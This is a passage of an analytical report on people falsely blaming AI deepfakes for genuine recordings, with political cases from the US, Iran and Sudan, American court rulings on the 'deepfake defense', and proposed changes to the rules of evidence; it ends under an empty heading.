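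Even the weaker version is wrong if it means that nobody bombed the school. Satellite images show the damage, and American officials never disputed that a strike had happened. A week after Trump's suggestion, Democracy Now!'s *Trump Says Images of Bombed Iran School Could Be "AI"* (2026) reported a new analysis by Sky News and the research group Forensic Architecture. They found that a second wave of missiles hit the neighbourhood while families and rescuers were still there. This report classes the question of who fired the missile that destroyed the school as disputed because it is officially unresolved, but the evidence against the United States is strong.

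Iran's government had made the suggestion easier to believe. Its embassy in Austria posted an AI-generated picture of a child's bloodied backpack and linked it to the school. The state-controlled Tehran Times shared another fake, which showed an American radar destroyed in Qatar. Mahsa Alimardani of WITNESS told Tuquero that "the regime illustrated real deaths with fabricated imagery", and that people who deny the bombing now use those fakes to support their denials. Some had already dismissed a real photograph of the burial site as fabricated.

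This supports the point of Don Fallis's snake analogy, since each exposed fake makes the genuine pictures a little less informative. But the fakes did not weaken the evidence from the satellite images, the missile fragments or the officials' own preliminary findings. The photograph of the graves was more vulnerable because most viewers saw it on its own.

Trump has faced no formal consequence for what he said about Minab. His administration has closed two offices that tracked foreign influence campaigns, one in the State Department and one in the FBI. Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council told Tuquero that this leaves the country "blind" while the White House seems determined to link any setback in the war to Iranian disinformation. If he is right, the government has fewer people who can check whether claims about Iranian fakes are true.

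### How commenters in Sudan judged a fake and a denial

Hardly any of these cases come with evidence of how ordinary people reasoned about them, but there is some from Sudan's civil war. Mohamed compared replies to Mubarak Ardol's false claim, which the public mostly ridiculed, with replies to an actual deepfake.

The deepfake was a voice recording that the presenter Jonny Gould posted on X in March 2024. In it, General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, the head of Sudan's army, seems to discuss an attack on civilians with a senior officer. Fact-checkers at Beam Reports found that AI had generated the recording. Mohamed sorted 106 of the most-liked replies and recorded up to three reasons from each distrustful comment.

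| | Gould's post (a real deepfake) | Ardol's statement (a false AI claim) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replies that distrusted the post | 82.1% | 91.4% |
| Replies that trusted it | 9.4% | 1.9% |
| Commonest reason for distrust | Distrust of the source (37% of reasons) | Disbelief that AI could have made the recording (35.2%) |
| Next commonest | Inconsistency with known facts (19.2%) | Ardol should answer for his words (23.4%) |

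Distrust means opposite things in the two columns. Commenters who distrusted Gould were mostly rejecting a fake, while those who distrusted Ardol were accepting that a recording was genuine. The commenters appear to have been right in both cases.

Only 10.3 percent of the commenters' reasons for distrusting Gould's post were about AI. Another 16.4 percent came from people who took the recording as real and objected to what Gould said about it. One of them argued that the army was right to use the buildings mentioned, because its enemies would have bombed them anyway. The deepfake had fooled these commenters, and they counted as distrustful only because they sided with the general. Mohamed concludes that the public's apparent resistance to deepfakes gives a misleading sense of safety.

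Ardol's case looks better, since the largest group of reasons concerned the recording. But many commenters judged him by his reputation, and one told him that people had long known his true nature. Commenters might have responded very differently to a popular politician with the same recording and excuse. The comparison can't test this because it covers only one post of each kind. Mohamed also removed comments with profanity, which probably excluded some of the angriest people.

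Ardol's statement also shows how one false allegation can support the next. He wrote that it was now easy to imitate anyone's voice, "even those who are deceased". Mohamed reads this as a reference to Hemedti, the rival commander. Many of the army's supporters had claimed that appearances showing Hemedti alive were AI. Anyone who believed he was dead already believed that convincing fakes of Sudanese leaders were circulating, and so had less reason to doubt Ardol.

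People have also mistaken fake recordings for real ones. In March 2024 somebody used AI to make a recording of Hemedti plotting with civilian politicians. People knew at first that it was AI-generated, but others later shared it as authentic, and national television broadcast it. Viewers in Sudan therefore have good reason to take seriously a claim that a recording is fake.

### Why collected cases mislead

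Incident databases are of limited use for finding out how many politicians have falsely blamed AI, or whether the number is rising, because they mostly record something else. The OECD, an organisation of mainly rich countries, runs a monitor that sorts news about AI into incidents, where AI has led to harm, and hazards, where it plausibly could. The monitor classifies Trump's suggestion about Minab as a hazard. Its AI-generated explanation is that there is no evidence yet of harm from AI-made images of the attack.

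That treats the imagined fakes as the danger. When someone falsely blames AI, the harm comes from the denial, and no AI need be involved. A count of incidents would therefore miss the Minab case, and a count of hazards would lump it with warnings about actual deepfakes. Databases of political deepfakes have the same problem, because a genuine recording doesn't belong in them.

Even a database built for the purpose would give a distorted picture. The cases above differ most in when the strongest evidence appeared.

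| Case | Class | Strongest evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack ad, 2023 | Shown false | Five years before the claim |
| Harris crowd, 2024 | Shown false | Four days before the claim |
| White House window, 2025 | Shown false | Hours before the claim |
| Robinson's posts, 2024 | Blanket denial shown false | Account details in the first report, admission 18 months later |
| Ingrassia's messages, 2025 | Disputed, evidence against him | Two participants, by the time of publication |
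| Waldron's audio, 2025 | Disputed, evidence for him | Detector result, almost at once |
| Tamil Nadu audio, 2023 | Disputed | None after nine months |
| Taiwanese hotel video, 2023 | Disputed | None by January 2024 |

Observers refuted a claim quickly only when the evidence against it already existed at the time the speaker made it. When it didn't exist, nobody was able to produce it later. The lies that can be identified with confidence are therefore careless ones, about events that were filmed, witnessed or traceable to an email address. If a liar blames AI only for a recording with no known source, his claim is classed as disputed, as are true claims about such recordings.

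When falsely blaming AI stops a story from being published, the public never hears the excuse. Paltzik sent Politico his statement about "this age of AI" before the story ran. If Politico had not found two participants to confirm the chat, its editors might have dropped the story. There is no way to know how often such excuses have worked.

Counting only claims that are shown to be false can make lying look much riskier than it is. Suppose that 100 politicians falsely blame AI. Reporters prove 30 of them wrong, 50 cases stay disputed, and editors drop the other 20 stories. Somebody who collects only the proven cases will see an exposure rate of 100 percent, when the real rate is 30 percent. In the earlier example of a politician who stands to gain 10 points and lose 20, lying is worth the risk as long as the chance of exposure is below one in three. It would therefore be worth the risk here,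 although the collected cases suggest otherwise.

Politicians caught falsely blaming AI don't always suffer for it. Trump's claims were exposed within a day or had been refuted in advance, and he suffered no obvious loss. Robinson and Ingrassia lost a great deal, but mostly because of what they had apparently written. Someone considering the same lie may conclude from the published cases that exposure is likely but need not do much harm. Aviv Ovadya, a researcher at Harvard, predicted in the Sun Journal that more politicians would blame AI as they saw others escape criticism by doing so, which he called "a contagion effect".

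A fairer count would start with the recordings instead of the denials. Researchers could collect every leaked recording or message embarrassing to a politician in one country over a year, including those that newsrooms received but did not publish. They would note whether each politician confessed, kept quiet, issued a plain denial or blamed AI, and then try to establish what really happened. Editors would have to share their files on abandoned stories, and many cases would remain unresolved, but the count would include at least some politicians who falsely blamed AI and weren't caught at the time.

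## Have false deepfake claims worked in court?

American judges have mostly been unimpressed by what lawyers call the deepfake defense, the argument that evidence against a party may be AI-generated. Sceptics expect it to do badly in court, partly because a party to a lawsuit usually can't walk away from the next question as a politician can. But judges have seldom punished anyone for trying it, and a lawyer who fails to convince the judge may still get to make the argument to the jury.

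### What Rules 901 and 104(b) require

Before jurors can consider an exhibit, the party offering it has to authenticate it by showing that it is what the party says it is. Federal Rule of Evidence 901(a) sets what courts call a "low bar". The appeals judge Grasz (2026) explains in *United States of America v. Bailey Belt* that the party needs only "a rational basis" for its claim. The trial judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could find that a recording is genuine.

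Rule 901(b) lists some acceptable kinds of proof. A witness who knows about the item can vouch for it, or its contents can match other evidence. A person can identify a voice they have heard "at any time under circumstances that connect it with the alleged speaker", as Lawfare quotes the rule, so one conversation several years ago may be enough.

Rule 104(b) deals with evidence that matters only if some disputed fact is true. A threatening voicemail, for example, counts against a defendant only if he left it. If there is enough evidence for a jury to conclude that he did, the judge admits the voicemail and the jury decides who left it. A judge who suspects a voice clone will normally still admit the recording if reasonable jurors could disagree.

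### Elon Musk's recorded statements

Walter Huang, an Apple engineer, died in 2018 when his Tesla hit a concrete barrier. His family sued, blaming the car's Autopilot driver-assistance system, and wanted to use recordings of Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, promoting Autopilot in interviews and talks. They asked Tesla to formally admit that the recordings were genuine. Its lawyers replied that they could neither admit nor deny it.

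In an April brief, Tesla (2023) argued that Musk, "like many public figures", was the subject of many deepfakes, including a fake TED Talk about cryptocurrency. Some of the disputed statements came from a TED Talk. Musk had looked at the recordings and said he couldn't recall the details. But Tesla's lawyers had also written that the company "does not expect the file has been altered or manipulated", so they cited deepfakes as a reason not to answer without alleging that the file was one.

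Judge Evette Pennypacker found Tesla's argument "deeply troubling", as Nayak and O'Kane (2023) reported in *Elon Musk’s lawyers argue recordings of him touting Tesla Autopilot safety could be deepfakes*. She wrote that Tesla's reasoning would let famous people say whatever they liked in public and then "hide behind the potential for their recorded statements being a deep fake". She ordered Musk to testify by video for up to three hours, but only about whether he was the person in the recordings. Tesla's lawyer told her that the company hadn't meant to suggest the recordings were deepfakes, and had raised the issue because deepfakes now exist.

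Pennypacker refused to sanction Tesla, finding that it had made efforts to respond. She also ordered the family's lawyers to reveal where they had found the recordings, which they had declined to do when Tesla asked. Once Tesla's lawyers had the web addresses, they compared the files with the online originals and concluded they could admit the recordings were authentic. In a June filing, Tesla (2023) argued that this made Musk's testimony unnecessary, but the family's lawyers still wanted it.

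Tesla had a fair complaint about the missing sources. But its lawyers already expected the files to be unaltered, and they could have said so without mentioning deepfakes. After months of argument, the dispute ended when someone compared the files with web pages, which didn't require a forensic expert.

### Raising the possibility before a jury

Guy Reffitt was the first person to stand trial over the January 6, 2021, attack on the US Capitol. Prosecutors had video from his helmet camera, in which he shouted that he was "packing heat" and intended to "take the Capitol". They also had a journalist's footage that seemed to show a holstered gun at his waist.

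At the trial in March 2022, Reffitt's lawyer asked an FBI agent whether she had heard of deepfakes. Two lawyers, Ferraro and Gurney (2022), describe the exchange in *The Other Side Says Your Evidence Is A Deepfake. Now What?* The agent called herself "woefully underprepared to answer any questions on it". When prosecutors objected, the judge asked Reffitt's lawyer for his good-faith basis. The lawyer said he was going to ask whether anyone had altered the government's digital exhibits, and the judge let him continue. The agent said she had no reason to think the images were deepfakes, but she hadn't checked.

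Mitchell, who reviewed the American cases as a law student, criticises the judge for allowing these questions when the lawyer had no evidence of AI manipulation. The lawyer later suggested in his closing argument that the footage might be fake, according to BuzzFeed News' *The Defense In The First Jan. 6 Trial's Closing Argument*. The jury convicted Reffitt on all five counts, and he got more than seven years in prison.

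The suggestion had little chance in this case because Reffitt's own messages and witness testimony matched the footage. Jurors who believed that someone had faked the gun would also have had to explain why Reffitt had written about carrying one. If the footage had been the only evidence, the agent's admission that she hadn't checked it could have weakened the prosecution's case more.

Before his trial, Joshua Doolin, another January 6 defendant, asked the judge to exclude YouTube videos of the riot. He argued that nobody could say who had handled them and that deepfake technology was "widely available and insidious". Prosecutors replied that the videos matched footage from police body cameras and the Capitol's surveillance system. They accepted that deepfakes exist, but said this affected only how much weight the jury should give the videos. The judge had not ruled by December 2022.

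An objection about AI partly succeeded at Kyle Rittenhouse's murder trial in Wisconsin in November 2021. The prosecutor wanted to use an iPad to zoom in on a video of one of the shootings. Rittenhouse's lawyer objected that Apple's software would use AI to create "what it thinks is there". Judge Bruce Schroeder told the prosecution to prove otherwise and gave it 15 minutes to find an expert. It found none, so the jurors watched the original clip on a large television.

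The jury acquitted Rittenhouse, but nobody can tell whether a closer view of the video would have mattered. His lawyer didn't claim that the shooting was a deepfake, and the original video stayed in evidence. The lawyer succeeded because the judge made the prosecution disprove, at very short notice, an unsupported suggestion about AI. If judges treated every deepfake claim this way, the deepfake defense would work much more often.

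### A threat in a familiar voice

In *United States v. Khalilian*, prosecutors had a voice recording that seemed to show the defendant making threats. His lawyers asked the judge to exclude it because it could be a deepfake. According to Mitchell, the prosecution proposed calling a witness who knew his voice to say that the recording sounded like him. The judge replied, "That's probably enough to get it in."

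The judge applied Rule 901 in the ordinary way. But recognising a voice is much better evidence for ruling out a human impostor than for ruling out a clone. Suppose a friend would recognise the defendant's real voice 95 percent of the time, mistake a stranger's voice for his 5 percent of the time, and mistake a good clone for his real voice 85 percent of the time. If the only alternative is that a stranger made the threats, the friend's testimony has a likelihood ratio of 95 divided by 5, or 19. If the alternative is a clone, the ratio is 95 divided by 85, or about 1.1, so the testimony is almost worthless.

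That doesn't mean the judge should have kept the recording out. The lawyers said only that it could be a deepfake, which is true of nearly any voice recording. A jury could still ask who would have wanted to clone this defendant's voice and how the recording reached the police.

### The lawyer in the restaurant

In August 2022 a website called Crypto Leaks released secretly filmed videos in which Kyle Roche, a partner in the law firm Roche Freedman, boasts of using lawsuits to harm the rivals of a cryptocurrency client. Roche left the firm, which changed its name to Freedman Normand Friedland. His complaints that he had been drunk and that the filming was illegal suggest that the conversation did take place.

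The firm was then representing investors suing the cryptocurrency company Dfinity in *Valenti v. Dfinity*. Dfinity asked the judge to disqualify the firm because of the videos. The firm responded in March 2023 with an expert's report, according to *Kyle Roche Hidden Video May Be Deepfaked, Expert Says* (Berg, 2023).

The expert, David Kalat, had good grounds for calling the videos edited. Somebody had cut hours of conversation down to minutes, disguised the other speakers' voices and added subtitles, and Crypto Leaks had never released the originals. His conclusion about AI was much weaker. According to FullyCrypto's *Crypto Leaks Videos Show “Extensive Signs of Tampering”*, he wrote that the manipulation "may include deepfake alterations", and there was little evidence of any.

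Like Alfonso Dastis's remarks about the Catalan photographs, the report combined a true statement that there had been some manipulation with a much broader suggestion. The judge sided with Dfinity. Mitchell quotes him as saying the deepfake allegation showed that the firm was "heavily invested in protecting its own interests", to the detriment of the investors it wanted to represent. Law360's *Valenti v. Dfinity USA Research LLC et al* records that he refused to let the firm lead the case because of its connections to Roche.

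Roche tried to use the same report in a separate dispute with a former partner, months after the deadline for expert evidence. He said he first thought of hiring an expert when a friend suggested it in February 2023. The court replied that the damage the videos did to his reputation had given him "ample incentive" to investigate sooner, as quoted in CoinGeek's *Judge rejects report that Roche Freedman Crypto Leaks videos were doctored*. The court rejected the report because it was late, so it didn't have to decide whether the videos were deepfakes. In *Valenti*, by contrast, the allegation itself counted against the firm.

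### Burnley v. Valentin

*Burnley v. Valentin* is the clearest example of a court rejecting an alleged voice clone. Burnley had accused his neighbours and the police of harassment, then settled. His agreement with one neighbour, Walburn, barred him from contacting Walburn's employer, LiveWire, about Walburn. On June 6, 2024, a man calling himself Tyrone Jackson phoned LiveWire and made derogatory claims about Walburn. LiveWire recorded the call.

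Walburn asked a federal court in Virginia to enforce the settlement. Burnley denied making the call. He argued that the speaker was either someone else or an imitation "made by artificial intelligence to 'clone' his voice" (quoted in eDiscovery Today's *Audio Recording is Authentic, Rules Court, Rejecting Deepfake Claims*).

Walburn answered with two sworn declarations, one from himself and one from Dustin Roskam, a manager at LiveWire. Roskam said that the company had recorded the call in the ordinary course of business and passed the file along internally before giving it to Walburn. Both men swore that the court's copy was an exact duplicate. Walburn also swore that he recognised Burnley's voice.

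Burnley objected that the declarations lacked their exhibits, that nobody had listed every employee with access to the file, and that Walburn needed a certificate of authentication. He also argued that it was unfair to authenticate a recording twenty months after the call. Magistrate Judge Mark Colombell rejected these objections in March 2026. He held that Rule 901 requires no certificate or other formal attestation, according to Berman, a lawyer who quotes the opinion in *Evidence Sufficient to Demonstrate that Audio Recording Was Not a Deepfake*. Testimony from a witness with knowledge is enough, and a gap in the record of who handled a file does not disqualify it if other proof shows that nobody materially altered it.

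The declarations did not prove that a human being was speaking on the call. Roskam could show that the file was an accurate record of a call to LiveWire, which ruled out later tampering. But if an enemy of Burnley's had phoned LiveWire using cloned speech, the company's recording would have been just as accurate.

Colombell treated the caller's identity as a separate question and held a hearing about it on March 4. The court listened to the recording, and Burnley cross-examined Walburn about how he knew the voice. "I have ears," Walburn answered. His identification was weak evidence that the voice was not a clone. He had spoken to Burnley only two or three times, four or five years earlier, though he had sometimes heard him outside, and he stood to gain if the court believed him.

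The rest of the evidence was stronger. Burnley had sworn in an earlier affidavit that he contacted FedEx, Walburn's previous employer, in 2023 and accused Walburn of using and selling drugs. The man who called LiveWire made nearly identical accusations. Walburn added that Tyrone Jackson was the name of one of Burnley's former neighbours, and that the caller knew where Walburn lived and parked his work truck. Anyone faking the call would have needed to know all this and have a sample of Burnley's voice.

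Colombell also offered Burnley the chance to swear that the voice wasn't his, and Burnley declined. The judge gave this refusal as his first reason for finding that Burnley was the caller. To see why a refusal matters, suppose that 90 percent of people whose voices had been cloned would take the oath, but only 40 percent of real callers would. Then 10 percent of cloning victims would refuse, compared with 60 percent of real callers, so a real caller would be six times as likely to refuse.

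By the standard of evidence applied to the political cases, this finding shows that Burnley's suggestion of a clone was false. He had to pay Walburn's costs and reasonable legal fees because he had broken the settlement, which had a clause requiring this. The judge did not fine him for blaming AI.

### Missing footage in the Belt case

Grasz's opinion was about missing footage, and AI came up in the case only at the end. Bailey Belt and his mother, Theodora, appealed their convictions for murdering Elijah Morrison in South Dakota in May 2023. A neighbour's security camera had recorded shouting, a fire and an assault. But the footage had gaps of up to 22 minutes, and Morrison's attackers ran him over with a car during one of them. The neighbour died before the trial, so she couldn't explain the gaps. The defence suggested she might have deleted clips to protect her niece.

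The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the convictions 2–1 in May 2026. Judge Grasz reasoned that the footage matched the other evidence, including the fire, the voices, the time of a police officer's arrival and a dark car on which investigators had found Morrison's blood. Some gaps in the footage fell when nothing was happening, which made selective deletion unlikely. Prosecutors did not have to "exclude all possibilities of tampering", and the jury could decide what the gaps meant.

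Judge Kelly dissented and would have ordered a new trial. No witness could name the camera's model or the phone app that stored its clips, so nobody knew whether the owner could have deleted any. The owner was also related to everyone present that night except the Belts.

In July the court refused to rehear the case. Judge Ralph Erickson dissented, according to Favro's *New Court Case Exemplifies Evidentiary Challenges with Deepfakes*. In the dissent, published with the Eighth Circuit's *United States of America v. Bailey Belt*, he argued that, given the rapid advances in AI video, "courts should be more stringent in considering foundation", meaning the preliminary proof that an exhibit is genuine.

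Favro presents the Belts' accusations as an example of the liar's dividend. That seems wrong, since they alleged deletion rather than fabrication, and nobody has shown that the allegation was false. But the ruling makes a deepfake defense harder in that court, because a judge who can admit a recording with unexplained gaps is unlikely to exclude one merely because AI could have made it.

### A deepfake offered as real evidence

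The low standard for admitting recordings as evidence makes it hard to exclude a real one, but it also makes it easier to get a fake one admitted. In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a California housing case, two plaintiffs representing themselves asked for judgment without a trial in March 2025. Their exhibits included two videos of a woman named Geri Haas apparently testifying for them.

Judge Victoria Kolakowski became suspicious because the woman's face barely moved and the footage looped. She compared the two videos with a third that seemed to show the real Haas. The accent, pauses and gestures differed, and the lips in the suspect videos didn't match the words. In another exhibit, someone had pasted a colour image of a man into a black-and-white picture from a doorbell camera.

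One plaintiff tried to blame Haas. Kolakowski answered that one video's metadata listed its source as an iPhone 6 Plus, which is too old to run Apple's AI features. This was much weaker evidence than the visible faults, because people can make deepfakes with other companies' software and can falsify metadata.

In September 2025 the judge ended the plaintiffs' case as a penalty for intentionally submitting false evidence, according to eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025). She decided against referring them for prosecution. TechSpot's *Judge dismisses lawsuit twice due to alleged deepfake video testimony* reports that in November she refused to reconsider. She also suspected other exhibits but wrote that she did "not have the time, funding, or technical expertise" to examine them properly.

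Judges can't rely on forgeries being as crude as the Mendones video, which Heaton, Cleary and Navin call "incredibly primitive" in *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts*. They say that anybody with a cheap subscription can now make a better one in moments. They describe a Florida woman who spent two days in jail after her former boyfriend allegedly used AI to fabricate text messages from her. Prosecutors took eight months to drop the charges.

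Some people who blame AI for a recording are telling the truth. In Pikesville, Maryland, police investigated a recording in which a school principal seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks. EDRM's *A Deep Dive Into the Pikesville, MD, Racist/Antisemitic Deepfake Audio* reports that police, with help from the FBI, concluded that another man had made it with AI. A judge who dismissed every deepfake defense as dishonest would be unfair to people like this principal.

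### "It is fake" and "it could be fake"

Most of the parties who raised deepfakes never quite said that AI had made the recording.

| Case | What the party argued | How the judge responded | Cost of arguing it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Huang v. Tesla | Could be fake | Ordered Musk to testify about it | The order to testify, but no sanctions |
| United States v. Reffitt | Could be fake | Allowed the questions | No reported penalty |
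| United States v. Khalilian | Could be fake | Said a familiar witness was "probably enough" | No reported penalty |
| Valenti v. Dfinity | Edited, and may include deepfakes | Held it against the law firm | Hurt the firm's bid to lead the case |
| Burnley v. Valentin | Another speaker or an AI clone | Found that Burnley was the caller | No separate penalty, but legal fees for breaking the settlement |

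For a liar, saying that a recording could be fake is safer than saying that it is fake. The weaker statement is almost always true, so it is hard to refute and isn't strictly a false AI claim. A lawyer can also make it without asking the client to swear to anything. But it rarely persuades a judge to exclude a recording, because the other side doesn't have to prove that fakery is impossible. It only needs enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find the recording authentic.

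When someone hints that a recording is fake, a judge can ask the person on it to say under oath whether it is real. Pennypacker's order would have made Musk say whether he gave the interviews, and Colombell gave Burnley the chance to deny the call under oath. Both were civil cases. In an American criminal trial, the defendant has a right not to testify, and jurors may not treat silence as a sign of guilt. The hint is therefore safest in criminal cases. It is also most useful there, because the defence needs only to raise a reasonable doubt.

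Lying is also more often worthwhile when being caught has few consequences. Apart from the law firm in *Valenti*, nobody in these cases clearly lost anything merely by mentioning deepfakes. Whether courts should require some evidence before a lawyer may mention them is a question for the rules of evidence and professional conduct.

### What published rulings leave out

Mitchell writes that deepfake allegations have affected "very few cases so far", with "staggeringly inconsistent results", but this is an impression from a handful of examples rather than a count. Counts of other AI problems in court are further along. Heaton and colleagues cite more than 350 documented American cases in which people representing themselves relied on false, AI-generated legal citations, and more than 200 involving legal professionals. False citations are easy to count because anyone can look up a case and find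 that it doesn't exist, whereas a deepfake claim may leave no written trace beyond a few questions to a witness.

Many disputes end before a judge rules, so a deepfake allegation can help the party making it even if no court ever examines it. Suppose a dismissed worker has a recording that gives her an 80 percent chance of winning $50,000, worth $40,000 on average. Her employer says the recording may be a deepfake, and she would have to spend $15,000 on an expert to answer this. A trial is now worth only $25,000 to her, so she should accept any settlement above that. The allegation could save the employer up to $15,000.

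False claims can also mislead the authorities before a trial. In March 2021 a Pennsylvania prosecutor charged a woman with harassment and announced that she had spread deepfakes that seemed to show girls on her daughter's cheerleading team drinking and vaping. Two months later the police dropped the deepfake allegation for lack of evidence. Ferraro and Gurney think the videos were probably real, and that the girls and their parents had called them fake to avoid embarrassment. This remains disputed, but if they are right, a prosecutor believed a false claim and publicly accused someone else because of it. A search of rulings on whether to admit recordings would not find this case.

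Jurors don't give reasons for a verdict. In a federal criminal trial, all twelve have to agree to convict. If a lawyer's talk of deepfakes had a 2 percent chance of leaving any one juror with a reasonable doubt, and the jurors made up their minds separately, there would be about a 22 percent chance of at least one holdout. But jurors argue with each other, so a lone doubter may give in or win others over. The tactic failed in Reffitt's case, but the evidence against him was strong, so we can't infer from his conviction how often it works when the evidence is weaker.

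Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher quoted by Ferraro and Gurney, predicts that jurors may start giving little weight to a video unless special technology proves it is genuine. She calls this a "reverse CSI effect", after the television series that supposedly taught jurors to expect forensic science in every case. If she is right, an honest party with an ordinary phone video could lose even when the other side never mentions AI. A mock-jury experiment could test her prediction by showing people the same trial with and without a lawyer's hint about deepfakes, and adding an expert's response for some of them.

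The results may also differ abroad, because Rule 104(b) leaves the dispute to a jury. At the International Criminal Court, judges decide the facts. Hinting that a recording is a deepfake should be less useful there, since a judge who doubts the recording has to give written reasons that an appeals chamber can review.

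## Should the rules of evidence change?

American courts admit almost any recording that a witness familiar with its subject can vouch for, and lawyers who hint that a recording is a deepfake rarely face a penalty. Some judges and law professors want new rules to keep out fakes, to discourage false deepfake claims, or both. Others think the present rules are good enough. A hypothetical case helps compare these views.

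A warehouse worker sues her former boss for $50,000. Her main evidence is a voicemail in which he says he fired her for reporting an injury. He did leave it, but he now says someone cloned his voice. She knows his voice well and still has the message on her phone. Phone company records showing a call from his number at the right time would cost her $200, and a forensic expert would cost $15,000. The boss's lawyer could merely point out that anyone can clone a voice, or the boss could swear that he never left the message.

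### Keeping the present rules

Riana Pfefferkorn argued in 2020 that courts already have the tools to deal with deepfakes, and she still holds that view, according to a talk summary published by Starling Lab (2026). *Litigation Strategies for Dealing with "Deepfake" Evidence in Federal Court*, a handout for lawyers by law professor Rebecca Delfino (2025), describes many of these tools. A lawyer who suspects a fake can make the other side say in writing when and where the recording was made, who was present and who has held it since. The lawyer can then ask for metadata, question witnesses and insist on the original. The court may reopen the case if new technology exposes a deepfake within a year of the judgment.

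Federal judges have seldom needed more than the existing rules. Only 15 of 931 judges in a survey had faced a deepfake challenge, according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI* (2026). Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges* reports that the survey also suggests that merely calling evidence a deepfake would fail as an objection in most federal courtrooms. Iowa's Supreme Court likewise held that merely suggesting a video could be a deepfake doesn't keep it out of evidence, according to internetcases (2026).

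The survey is better evidence about deepfake claims than about actual deepfakes, because a judge who admitted a convincing fake that nobody challenged would truthfully report having had no deepfake cases.

Under the present rules, the worker can get the voicemail admitted by testifying that she recognises her boss's voice. This costs her almost nothing, even if he swears he didn't leave the message. But his side may then tell the jury that somebody cloned his voice, and she must either spend $15,000 on an expert or trust the jurors to believe her. A forged voicemail would be admitted just as easily, since the person offering it could give the same testimony.

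William Matthewman, who writes from a judge's perspective, calls the current rules "insufficient" in *The Coming Use and Misuse of Artificial Intelligence in the Courtroom*. In a paper introduced by Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026), Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier question whether judges and jurors can distinguish genuine from synthetic media reasonably well, or at least notice when they can't. The present rules work only if people can do at least one of these. If they can't, they need other evidence of where a recording came from, which the present rules allow but don't always require.

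### Making the challenger go first

Maura Grossman, a computer science professor, and Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge, have urged the federal judiciary to adopt a new rule. *Judicial Approaches to Acknowledged and Unacknowledged AI-Generated Evidence* (Grossman and Grimm, 2025) distinguishes between evidence that everyone agrees is AI-generated and evidence that one side calls authentic and the other calls a deepfake. The voicemail belongs in the second group. Grossman and Grimm worry that the present rules could let a prejudicial fake reach the jury.

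NAPCO's *The End of Reality?* (2025), a guide for court leaders, quotes the rule they propose. The boss would first have to convince the judge that a jury "reasonably could find" that AI had fabricated or altered the voicemail. If he did, the worker could use the voicemail only by showing that its "probative value outweighs its prejudicial effect on the party challenging the evidence". Probative value is how much the evidence helps prove a disputed fact, and prejudicial effect is the unfair harm it may do.

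An allegation without evidence fails at the first step. If the boss's lawyer says only that anyone can clone a voice, the worker needs to answer just that one objection to win.

If the boss produces some evidence of cloning, the second step is harder for her than the present Rule 403, which lets a judge exclude evidence only when the danger of unfair prejudice or similar harm "substantially" outweighs the evidence's value. Under Grossman and Grimm's wording, the judge would exclude the voicemail even if the danger and the value were equal. The comparison would also be awkward because the voicemail could decide the case, which makes it very valuable if genuine and very harmful if forged. The judge can't weigh the two without estimating how likely it is to be genuine.

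The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which drafts changes to the federal rules, has a working draft under which judges would assess this likelihood directly. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives the text of the draft, Rule 901(c). The challenger must first present "evidence sufficient to support a finding of fabrication" by generative AI. The other side must then show that the item is "more likely than not authentic". A judge who was 60 percent sure that the voicemail was genuine would have to admit it under this test, but might exclude it under Grossman and Grimm's.

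Once the boss gets past the first step, the worker's testimony that she recognises his voice will not ordinarily meet the higher standard, according to the committee's explanatory note, because a person who knows the speaker may mistake a deepfake for the real thing. But she may not need the $15,000 expert. Suppose the judge starts out thinking that the voicemail is as likely to be forged as genuine. Suppose also that phone records, which cost $200, would show a matching call for 99 percent of genuine voicemails and 10 percent of forged ones, since forgers can fake a number. A matching call would then have a likelihood ratio of about 10 and raise the probability that the voicemail is genuine to 91 percent. Someone who had kept only a forwarded audio file, with no record of the call, might have to pay for the expert or lose the evidence.

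The draft doesn't settle whether the boss's sworn denial is enough to get him past the first step. A judge applying the "sufficient to support a finding" standard normally asks what a reasonable jury could believe, not who is telling the truth. If the denial is enough, a liar can make the worker meet the higher standard by committing perjury. If it isn't, a man whose voice really was cloned may get no inquiry if his word is all he has to offer. The judge can't easily tell the two men apart at this stage, because both say the same thing. Requiring an oath would still discourage some liars, as Burnley's refusal to swear suggests.

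### A hearing before trial

In *Deepfakes in Court*, Gao, Pulice, Subrahmanian and colleagues argue that judges can solve much of the problem without a new rule if they start early. Lawyers in federal civil cases already meet before trial to plan the exchange of evidence. The paper proposes that judges use these meetings to make both sides raise any suspicion that evidence was made with AI, then give them time to gather evidence and hire experts. At a hearing well before trial, the judge would consider how likely a disputed item is to be fake and what harm it would do if it were. The jury would decide whether the item was authentic only if it passed the Rule 403 test.

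Their main reason for keeping some disputed recordings from jurors is that people can't simply forget a fake. They cite a 2022 study which found that false information stays in memory after it is corrected and competes with the correction. In a 2020 study, corrections worked less well when the false information came from a credible source and people had heard it several times.

In the worker's case, an early hearing would force the boss to commit to a position before trial, so his lawyer couldn't surprise her with the cloning theory in front of the jury. She would also have time to get the phone records. She would probably win, since Rule 403 favours admission and the records support her. But her lawyer would have to prepare for an extra hearing. If that took 20 hours at $250 an hour, it would cost her $5,000 before any expert fees.

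An expert with a detector might not help much. Gao and colleagues tested four well-known detectors on 100 real videos and 200 deepfakes. They wrongly flagged 0 to 15 percent of the real videos but missed 71 to 99 percent of the fakes in each set. A verdict of "real" from tools like these would add almost nothing to the worker's case.

Judges are more likely to catch a fake at an early hearing than in a dispute that begins in the middle of a trial, but they may use Rule 403 too readily. A vivid recording would be especially harmful if it were forged, so a judge who thinks only about that possibility may exclude a genuine recording that is the best evidence in the case. The memory research doesn't help the judge decide whether a recording is fake.

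Courts also don't always have time to wait for experts. The paper's own example is a lawsuit over fake material about a presidential candidate, set three months before the 2028 election. Experts might need most of that time, and a judge who waited for them could rule too late to protect the candidate.

### Letting the judge decide

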